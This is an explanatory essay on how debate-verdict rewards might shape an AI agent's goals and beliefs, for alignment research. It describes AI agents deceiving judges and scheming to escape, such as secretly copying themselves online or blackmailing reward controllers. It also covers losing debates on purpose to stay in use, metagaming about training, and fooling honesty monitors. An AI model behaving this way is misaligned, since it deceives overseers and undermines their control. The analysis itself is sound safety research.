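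Nobody has measured what a brain-like agent would come to want if debate verdicts were its reward signal. The predictions come mainly from Byrnes's theory and his critics, along with a mathematical toy model and a few observations of language models.

### Lying and getting caught

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes compares a negative reward for lying with what sounds like a much worse idea, a negative reward for getting caught lying. The two are the same in practice, because the reward function can't react to a lie that nobody notices.

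Verdicts have the same limitation. On the misconception questions, the rule "tell the truth" loses four times out of five, while "tell the truth unless the judge would rather hear something else" usually wins on every kind of question. Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that an agent's motivation gradually moves to whichever rule fits the rewards more consistently.

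An agent could come to want the win without ever deciding to deceive anyone. Byrnes imagines an agent that earns rewards for saying things it believes. Sooner or later it says something it only 95% believes, just as confidently, and earns the same reward. Then it tries 90%. Since the reward never depends on the belief, the agent comes to value making such statements whether or not it believes them. It may not think about judges at all. The best outcome Byrnes considers plausible is an agent that dislikes cheating in ways other people could detect, and he thinks even that would be very bad.

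Byrnes expects such an agent to *scheme*, meaning that it would cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm unnoticed. It might want to send a secret copy of itself onto the internet, where it could gather money and computing power or blackmail the people who control the reward. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because learning doesn't always find the most rewarding strategy. The 83% and 89% example supports only the beginning of the argument, because telling the judge what the judge wants to hear is very different from wanting to escape.

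**Catching more lies.** Shah, one of MONA's developers, objected in the comments that Byrnes assumes the misbehaving AI has perfect abilities but any AI helping the judge is flawed. The helpers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. The example supports Shah here. If the helpers reduced the misconception questions from 10% to 1%, selective lying would gain only 0.6 percentage points, and the agent would need a clue 132 times as common on those questions as on others.

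Byrnes replied that such helpers wouldn't stop the agent from wanting to misbehave. He compared the agent to a child who enjoys climbing trees and may come to want to go to outer space as a result. It's easy to keep the child out of space, but preventing the wish would mean preventing every climb. Nobody has tested whether a few successful lies are enough to give an agent like this a general taste for lying.

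Designers could also set traps, known as honeypots, by choosing a question on which the judge seems to hold a misconception but actually knows better, then seeing whether the agent lies. Byrnes thinks this is a useful check but doesn't expect it to change the agent's desires. A prisoner who is caught trying to escape a few times still wants to leave, and will do so if a riot leaves the front door open. Likewise, someone who buys a bad scone learns to avoid that scone but still likes good ones.

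Traps can still change what the agent does. If half of the questions that look like misconceptions are traps, q can't rise above 50% until the agent learns to tell them apart from real misconceptions, so the truth remains the better choice until then. Byrnes expects very capable AIs to learn this.

Byrnes argues that the agent may not learn "be honest" just because it is simpler than a rule with an exception, since reinforcement learning handles exceptions well. A game-playing program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he also doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require the agent to work out what another person believes. He is fairly sure that an agent would first learn to avoid getting caught, because it can see when people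 are annoyed. A debater can likewise see the judge's votes, but it may never see the truth about the patient.

**Experience with today's models.** Developers have trained many language models on human ratings without producing one that wants to launch a coup. Byrnes thinks this is weak evidence, because such training adds few abilities, limits how far the model can change, and usually rewards short tasks. A weak learner that over-exploits a flawed reward might write "bean bean bean", but a good planner with the same reward could pursue its strange goal intelligently. He also notes that newer models, trained on tasks with checkable answers, have often lied and cheated.

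Another commenter thinks statisticians solved this problem decades ago, and proposes that the reward function track its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from each estimate. A familiar argument worth 0.80 ± 0.02 would then count as 0.70, and a strange one worth 0.95 ± 0.10 as 0.45. This would discourage wild experiments but still let the agent investigate them cautiously. It would do little about a misconception the judge holds firmly, because after a few hundred verdicts the estimate for the false answer would be precise. The uncertainty would have to cover whether the judge is right, which can't be measured from verdicts alone.

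### Reward as a shaping force

Some of this discussion assumes that an agent trained on verdicts will want verdicts. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening whatever computations came before it. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish develops routines for recognising rubbish, looking for it and putting it away, but need not care about the reward.

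A debater trained on verdicts might similarly develop habits of checking drug interactions, citing guidelines and leaving out minor side effects. It could reach 89% this way without wanting to win, because its habits would reflect the judge's misconceptions. Turner's argument therefore suggests that the agent is less likely to plot to seize the reward button, but not that its answers will be more truthful.

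Turner distinguishes tampering with the reward itself from finding an unintended way to do well on a task, which he agrees today's models often do. As evidence that tampering is rare, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude by stages to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But judge hacking is an unintended way to do well at debate, so the rarity of tampering offers little reassurance about verdicts.

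Others think Turner's claim is too broad. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the essayist Gwern considers reward the target of a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and it asks for proofs either way. Byrnes takes a position between the two for a brain-like agent. The agent judges plans by its learned values, not by the reward it expects, but "winning the verdict" can become one of those values.

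Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that it would have to take hold early in training, before a system knew what reward was. People, for example, come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. He no longer applies this argument to language models, because they have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. A brain-like agent falls between these two cases. It starts out knowing nothing, but it must understand language, judges and winning before it can debate. By its first verdict, it can already think "I want to win this", and the verdict can strengthen that thought. But it may also have had years to acquire other values.

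### Would an honest start last?

Byrnes thinks those earlier values have an advantage. Once the value function predicts rewards well, its prediction errors disappear and nothing else gains credit, so the first set of values that fits tends to stay. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

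Suppose the designers first train the agent on questions with known answers, until it values telling the truth at 0.9 and telling a falsehood at 0.1. On the ordinary 90% of questions, the judge's verdicts agree with these values. The average temporal-difference error is zero, so competing motives don't get stronger. But on the misconception questions, telling the truth earns an average reward of 0.2 instead of 0.9. The agent's honest values don't predict the reward there, so blocking can't protect them.

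If the agent learns separate values for those questions, its value for telling the truth will fall towards 0.2. That is still above the popular answer's 0.1, so an agent that always followed its highest-scoring thought would keep telling the truth and losing. But suppose the agent happens to share the judge's misconception on two of these questions and wins both debates. If it corrects a tenth of its prediction error after each debate, the value of the popular answer rises from 0.1 to 0.19 and then to 0.27, above the value of the truth.

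An agent that plans ahead doesn't have to discover by accident that the popular answer wins. Its world model predicts that the judge will accept that answer, so giving it looks attractive as soon as winning has any value. The agent then has to value honesty enough to make up the difference. Suppose a win is worth 1 to the agent, so that on these questions the popular answer is worth 0.8 and the truth is worth 0.2 plus whatever the agent gains from being honest. The agent stays honest if that gain is more than 0.6. But each time it loses by being honest, it tends to value honesty less, so something other than the verdicts would have to restore that value.

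The agent might try to protect its honesty by refusing to tell its first successful lie, a benign kind of exploration hacking. The same tactic would preserve bad values equally well, and it works only if the agent notices the danger in time. That could be hard, because going from 100% to 95% belief in a claim is a less obvious step than trying an addictive drug for the first time. Starting out honest would probably keep the agent truthful on most questions for a long time, but would protect it much less on questions where the judge is wrong.

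### When would the agent start thinking about the judge?

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to predict when training leads an AI to reason about reward. Each time the AI attempts a task, it either thinks about how to get a high reward or relies on skills specific to that task. Whichever approach gets more reward becomes more common, and the AI also gets better at the one it uses. With a single task, thinking about reward can become the dominant approach because it works better from the start, or because the AI improves at it faster.

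When a model trains on many tasks, what it learns on one can carry over to others. If thinking about reward helps on average, and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills do, then a greater variety of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant. In the simulations, more variety could make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start. On a log-log plot of variety against initial frequency, the boundary between where reward-seeking became dominant and where it didn't was roughly a straight line.

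An agent that debates medicine, law and engineering before one judge seems close to the case where reward-seeking wins, because predicting the judge's vote is useful in all three subjects. In work at Google DeepMind, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. The toy model also assumes that either approach can eventually earn a perfect score. With the flawed judge in the example, honest skill can't earn more than 83%, so thinking about the judge has a permanent advantage.

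A much simpler calculation gives a sense of how long this might take. Suppose the agent gains 6 percentage points by thinking about the judge, and nothing carries over between subjects. The odds that it thinks this way grow exponentially:

odds after n debates = starting odds × e^(0.06 × η × n)

Here η (eta) is the speed of learning. With η at 0.1, an agent that starts out thinking about the judge in 1% of debates does so in half of them after about 770 debates. If it starts at 0.01%, a hundred times less often, the delay only doubles, to about 1,540 debates.

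One reader pointed out that the toy model ignores how much effort each kind of thinking takes, and that differences in effort might favour simple habits over elaborate reasoning about reward. The same reader noted that arithmetic also carries over between tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Checking facts would carry over between subjects too, so variety could strengthen both good reasoning and attention to the judge. Byrnes asked whether the model was meant to separate good outcomes from bad ones, and was told it wasn't. An agent that thinks about reward may behave well if it imagines a good judge.

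Measurements may eventually replace some of these assumptions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A method like this could show how much of a debater's interest in the judge comes from the verdicts.

The agent might also want something close to winning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that want a high reward for the current task, and others that mainly want to keep their influence over what the AI does later. A debater that wanted to win the current debate would be easier to detect. Designers could honestly offer it control of its own training in a sealed environment, and it would probably give itself the highest reward. A debater that wanted lasting influence might turn the offer down, or lose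 a debate on purpose, if that helped it stay in use. Redwood Research warns that training against the visible signs of reward-seeking could produce models that seek influence in this less visible way. The test itself is risky with a continual learner, because an agent that had once given itself the highest reward would remember what it was like.

### Agents that foresee how a reward will change them

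Some language models already reason about how developers grade and train them, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*. By the end of training focused on abilities, this reasoning was so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether a model thought it was in training. The models can also misjudge what earns a reward. A model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Similarly, a debater could become dishonest by appealing to a misconception that the judge doesn't hold.

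In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might change future models. They noticed this while reading transcripts of ordinary tests for Apollo Research. The model sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, or thought about what kind of agent it wanted to be. Nobody had prompted this, and the tests didn't mention training. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking, and warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them.

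An honest brain-like debater could in theory use similar reasoning to justify a lie. On a misconception question, it could predict that telling the truth would lose the debate, and that losing would make it slightly less honest. It could then lie to protect its honesty. An agent that only wanted to win would give the judge the same answer. The reward would strengthen both the lie and the reasoning behind it, so the agent might lose the honesty it was trying to protect.

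Continual learning removes one reason for an agent to fake good behaviour. Højmark and Newman worry about a model that behaves well during training and pursues its own goals afterwards, but a continual learner has no separate period after training. It would have to keep pretending for as long as the verdicts continued, or until it found questions that the judge couldn't check.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

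Byrnes thinks that rewards based only on behaviour can't solve this problem, and looks to human social instincts for an alternative. He imagines a supernatural being who offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever know, because his brain's reward function responds to what he is thinking, and the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant.

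*Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (Byrnes, 2025) uses the example of a spider to explain how this could work. The brain has innate circuits that can detect a spider in view, but they can't directly detect one when the eyes are closed. If the reward depended only on those circuits, people would learn that closing their eyes solves the problem. Byrnes suggests that a learned predictor also feeds into the reward function. Because "there is a spider nearby" resembles "I can see a spider", the predictor produces a real negative reward for both.

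In a debate, a lie that the critic exposes is like the visible spider, and an unnoticed lie is like the hidden one. An honesty assessor could learn from exposed lies and then penalise similar thoughts even when the judge suspects nothing. But it mustn't learn from the verdicts on unexposed lies, or it would come to treat them as harmless. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids a similar mistake by updating its sense of other people mainly when they are physically present. Designers could copy this by teaching the agent certain facts, checking whether it denied them in debates, and updating the assessor only on those cases.

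A lie on a misconception question raises the chance of winning by 0.6, so for the truth to be the better choice, the penalty multiplied by the assessor's chance of detecting the lie must be more than 0.6. With a penalty of 1 and a 90% chance of detection, lying earns 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 on average, and the truth earns 0.2. If the agent finds a way of thinking about the lie that the assessor detects only half the time, lying earns 0.3 and is again the better choice. A bigger penalty would help, but an honest agent would then lose more reward whenever the assessor raised a false alarm.

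One commenter on Byrnes's essay asked whether this just moves the problem, since an agent that can learn to hide lies from a judge might also learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, because some rewards that depend on thoughts, such as curiosity, don't prevent scheming. Disguising a thought does seem harder than disguising a sentence, because the agent needs the thought to plan the lie. But through random variation and reward, the agent could learn to exploit the assessor's weaknesses without planning to, as it does with a model of the judge.

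The human example is also less reassuring than it appears. Another commenter pointed out that for most of history people felt little concern about slaves suffering in front of them, and argued that culture supplies much of modern morality. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes himself worries that an AI might care about the wrong group of beings, or that human honesty depends on people having roughly equal power. He also worries that if an agent has both honesty and desires about future outcomes, those desires could gradually overwhelm its honesty.

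Leaving the assessor unchanged most of the time is also a problem, because its concept of honesty would have to cover situations it never learned about. For example, the agent might call its unnamed group of patients "older patients who don't eat much", which is inaccurate but the closest description the judge will understand. Unlike a person, the assessor couldn't think about whether this was honest and would just produce a number.

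Even an accurate honesty assessor would measure only whether the agent believed what it said, so an agent that came to share the judge's misconceptions would pass and still win 89% of its debates.

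## Would learning to win arguments distort what the agent believes?

An agent that shared the judge's misconceptions could want only to tell the truth and still give wrong answers, so its beliefs are a separate problem from its goals. Nobody has tested how years of verdicts would affect the beliefs of a brain-like agent. The predictions come from Byrnes's theory, and most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people argued for a side they had been assigned.

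### How a reward could influence a belief

Rewards train the agent's value function but not its world model, so a verdict can't directly make a false claim look true. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* considers what might go wrong if rewards trained perception as well. An animal that survives a lion attack should become less inclined to go near lions. If its visual system learned by the same rule, the animal would also become less inclined to see them, because seeing a lion is unpleasant.

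A debater with that flaw might stop noticing the drug interactions that had made it lose debates. A brain-like agent has some protection against this. If it wins by claiming that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and then reads about a patient who took both and bled, its world model still learns from the bleeding, regardless of what the judge thought.

In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes points out that an agent's values can affect its beliefs indirectly. They influence what it reads, whom it talks to and what it thinks about, which determines the data its world model learns from. In his example, someone working out how to open a coconut keeps the attractive thought of the open coconut in mind throughout the search, so every step feels worthwhile. An engineer looking for ways their own design could fail has to keep the failure in mind, so each step is unpleasant and they give up at the first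 excuse. This is why companies often give the job to a separate "red team", whose members want the design to fail.

A debater's preparation would work similarly. Suppose the effort of reading a study subtracts 0.1 from an action's score, while the thought of winning adds 0.3 and the thought of losing subtracts 0.3. Looking for support then scores 0.2, and looking for reasons it might be wrong scores −0.4. Debate gives the agent some reason to look for objections, since a proposer that expects an objection can prepare an answer. But the answer only needs to satisfy the judge, and once the agent has one that does, it has little reason to ask whether the objection was right.

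Byrnes thinks value also affects the world model more directly. In his account, the brain treats the sense that something is good or bad as an input, like hunger, and uses it to form concepts. For example, "talented" is partly a compliment, so it is hard to apply to a dancer one dislikes. The agent's concept of a well-supported claim might similarly come to include having won debates. With the mostly reliable judge from the earlier example, a win is fairly good evidence for a claim on most questions, but bad evidence on those where the judge is wrong.

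Byrnes doubts that designers could remove motivated reasoning completely. He argues that an AI doing original science has to direct its own thinking and choose what to learn, and that its desires will sometimes distort those choices. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, suggested that the thought assessors could use different settings when the agent is looking for flaws. Byrnes guessed, without much confidence, that this wouldn't work, because an agent often looks for flaws and makes plans at the same time.

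### Arguing the same side twenty times

Suppose the agent argues in twenty debates that a new painkiller is safe with warfarin. Half of the thousands of existing case reports support this claim. The agent reads ten reports before each debate, and because it searches for support, seven of the ten are favourable on average. It checks only the three unfavourable ones for flaws and discards one of them.

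After twenty debates, the agent has kept 140 favourable reports and 40 unfavourable ones. If it judges by the reports it has kept, it will believe that 78% of the evidence supports the painkiller, when the true figure is 50%. This would happen even though no reward trained its world model and every report it read was real.

A good world model could correct for this. If it has learned that such searches find support 70% of the time even when the evidence is evenly balanced, it would predict the 140 favourable reports. But the agent would have to remember how it found each report and think of making the correction, and that thought is unattractive for the same reason that looking for flaws is.

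Stopping early causes a different problem, because the agent would know less than it could. If it read reports in random order and stopped after three favourable ones, it would also read three unfavourable ones on average, so its sample would stay balanced over many debates. But if the sixtieth report explained which patients were in danger, an agent that could win after reading six would never read it.

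### What arguing does to people

In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele report field experiments at four international debating competitions, which assign sides at random. The 473 debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, and could win money for accuracy. Each side gave the statements that helped its case a higher probability than the other side did, by about 7 percentage points. Debaters also rated their own side's chance of winning in other rooms about 6 points higher than their opponents rated it.

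An hour of debate did not close either gap, though a modest change could have gone undetected. On the second day of the two online competitions, the gap on factual questions was still about four fifths of its post-debate size. Schwardmann and colleagues also asked debaters to divide money between charities, and found only weak signs of a shift before the debate. Overall, the effects were about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies.

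One of the best-known laboratory studies is *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock and three colleagues. Pairs of people read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000, and each person forecast what a real judge had awarded. Some pairs learned which side they were on before reading, and others only after making their forecasts.

Knowing their roles first widened the gap between the two sides' forecasts by 0.93 standard deviations, and pairs who knew their roles settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment with largely similar results, but Schwardmann and colleagues calculated that the effect on forecasts in the replication was only 0.39 standard deviations.

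Legal training doesn't seem to prevent the bias. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, assigned 391 law students to argue for one side of a Supreme Court case or to play a judge. In most classes, the students argued the case and predicted the result within 40 minutes of learning their roles. Half of the students who argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with a fifth of their opponents and two fifths of the judges. Spamann notes that a 30-point difference between the two sides is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased, so the bias may vary widely between people.

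Moral judgements can shift too. *More Than a Feelin'* describes a study by Eigen and Listokin of law students in moot court competitions, which are practice appeals. After typically spending more than 30 hours on the case, the students thought both the evidence and the moral value of the arguments strongly favoured whichever side they had to represent. Practising lawyers' forecasts also lean towards their own side, but this is weaker evidence because lawyers have some choice over which side they represent.

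### Better at judging than at arguing

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's *argumentative theory of reasoning* offers an explanation for these results. They propose that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people, so it produces arguments for one's own side, and people convince themselves as a by-product. They also argue that people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own, so a group whose members disagree can reach the truth even though each member argues one-sidedly.

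The debating competitions give the unfavourable half some support. During preparation, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. If they are right, a one-sided collection of arguments, like the agent's collection of case reports, explains only part of these shifts. The rest may come from how people interpret the evidence they already have.

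The competitions also partly fit the favourable half. Differences between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters shrank during the debates, but those between the assigned sides did not. The debaters seem to have learned from each other about matters they weren't defending at the time. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who only read a debate also became more accurate.

The theory gives a reason to expect good verdicts when debaters are one-sided, but it is less reassuring about the effect on the agent. People can discard a debate's losing arguments more easily than a continually learning agent can discard the habits that produced them. The theory also depends on real disagreement, and two copies of one agent may argue for opposite answers while sharing the same mistaken assumptions.

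### Would random sides or judging help?

If the agent argued for the painkiller in ten of the twenty debates and against it in the other ten, its errors would cancel, and it would believe that 50% of the evidence was favourable. With twelve debates for and eight against, it would believe 56%. Random assignment therefore works well when the same question comes up repeatedly.

Most questions probably wouldn't come up twenty times, so randomly assigned sides would have little chance to balance out on each one. If the agent argued a thousand questions once each, it would end up with a thousand beliefs that leaned toward the sides it was given. Those beliefs might be correct on average, but a patient who asks about one drug needs the belief about that drug to be correct. The competition debaters were also assigned sides at random, and their beliefs still shifted. Random assignment also conflicts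 with letting the proposer choose its own answer, as Google DeepMind's experiments did. A proposer that defends what it already believes will collect more support for that belief each time.

Making the agent judge a question it has just argued would probably do little to remove the bias from arguing it. Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner report in *Role Induced Bias in Court* that people who had acted as prosecutor or defence counsel still made biased predictions after giving up the role, even when they expected a substantial payment for accuracy. Spamann reminded some students to answer as neutral observers, but this had no detectable effect on the bias. In the debating competitions, raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference.

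Having the agent judge questions it hasn't argued looks more promising. The competitions' adjudicators gave factual estimates that fell between those of the two sides. Their accuracy gave them a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65% for the debaters, although adjudicators may also know more. An agent that spent half its time as a judge would at least read some evidence without wanting a particular result. Its reward for judging would have to depend on something other than agreement with the usual judge, or it would learn that judge's misconceptions.

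Having the agent form an opinion before it learns its side may also help. According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the 1995 bargaining experiment was based on the idea that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. Designers could have the agent read the evidence and record a probability before they tell it which side to argue, then compare its later beliefs with that record.

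Making people look for flaws in their own case was the most successful remedy in these experiments. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the motorcycle lawsuit again with 49 pairs of business students. In about half the pairs, both people had to list the weaknesses of their own case before forecasting the award. The two sides' forecasts differed by an average of $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others, and 96% of these pairs settled, compared with 65% of the others. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to have it but thought they were immune.

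Designers could similarly reward the agent for finding weaknesses in an answer it had defended. This would counteract the unpleasantness that Byrnes describes. But the reward would have to depend on whether the weaknesses were real. Otherwise, the agent would learn to attack correct answers, as the critics in the mathematics debates did.

Another commenter, Carl Shulman, suggested rewarding AIs for doing well in forecasting tournaments. Byrnes thought this was a good idea as one motivation among several. He points out that people rarely fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong, whereas false political beliefs seldom harm them directly. He expects a sufficiently smart AI to see that accurate beliefs are useful and to develop habits that protect them. His argument is most convincing for subjects where the agent's mistakes have consequences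 that correct it. A debater always benefits from accurate beliefs about the judge, but it benefits from accurate beliefs about medicine only when the judge can distinguish accurate medical claims from inaccurate ones.

### How far the human evidence applies

The human experiments measure the effect of having a side to defend. People's beliefs shifted within minutes, before any verdict had rewarded them, so the results don't show what thousands of rewards would add. Debating experience might even reduce the shift. On factual questions, the beliefs of debaters with more than the median years of experience shifted less than half as much as those of the others, though both groups were equally overconfident about their side. But the experienced debaters debated as a hobby and spent most of their lives learning from other things.

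An artificial agent could also keep better records than a person. Its designers could log every search it ran and every report it discarded, and use the log to estimate how one-sided its reading had been. Correcting the resulting beliefs would be harder, since the designers can't read its world model directly.

People may also have a reason to believe their own arguments that a machine would lack, because someone who doesn't believe what they are saying may look nervous. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment in which raising people's confidence made them more persuasive, through both their words and their manner. The debating competitions gave only weak evidence that believing one's side earned higher scores. A judge who reads text can't see a nervous face, and a language model can learn to sound authoritative whether or not it is right.

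Designers could accidentally recreate that pressure by adding an honesty assessor, because an agent that sincerely believed a popular falsehood would escape the penalty for lying. The agent couldn't simply decide to believe the falsehood, but if a habit of selective reading led it to that belief, the verdicts would reward the habit.
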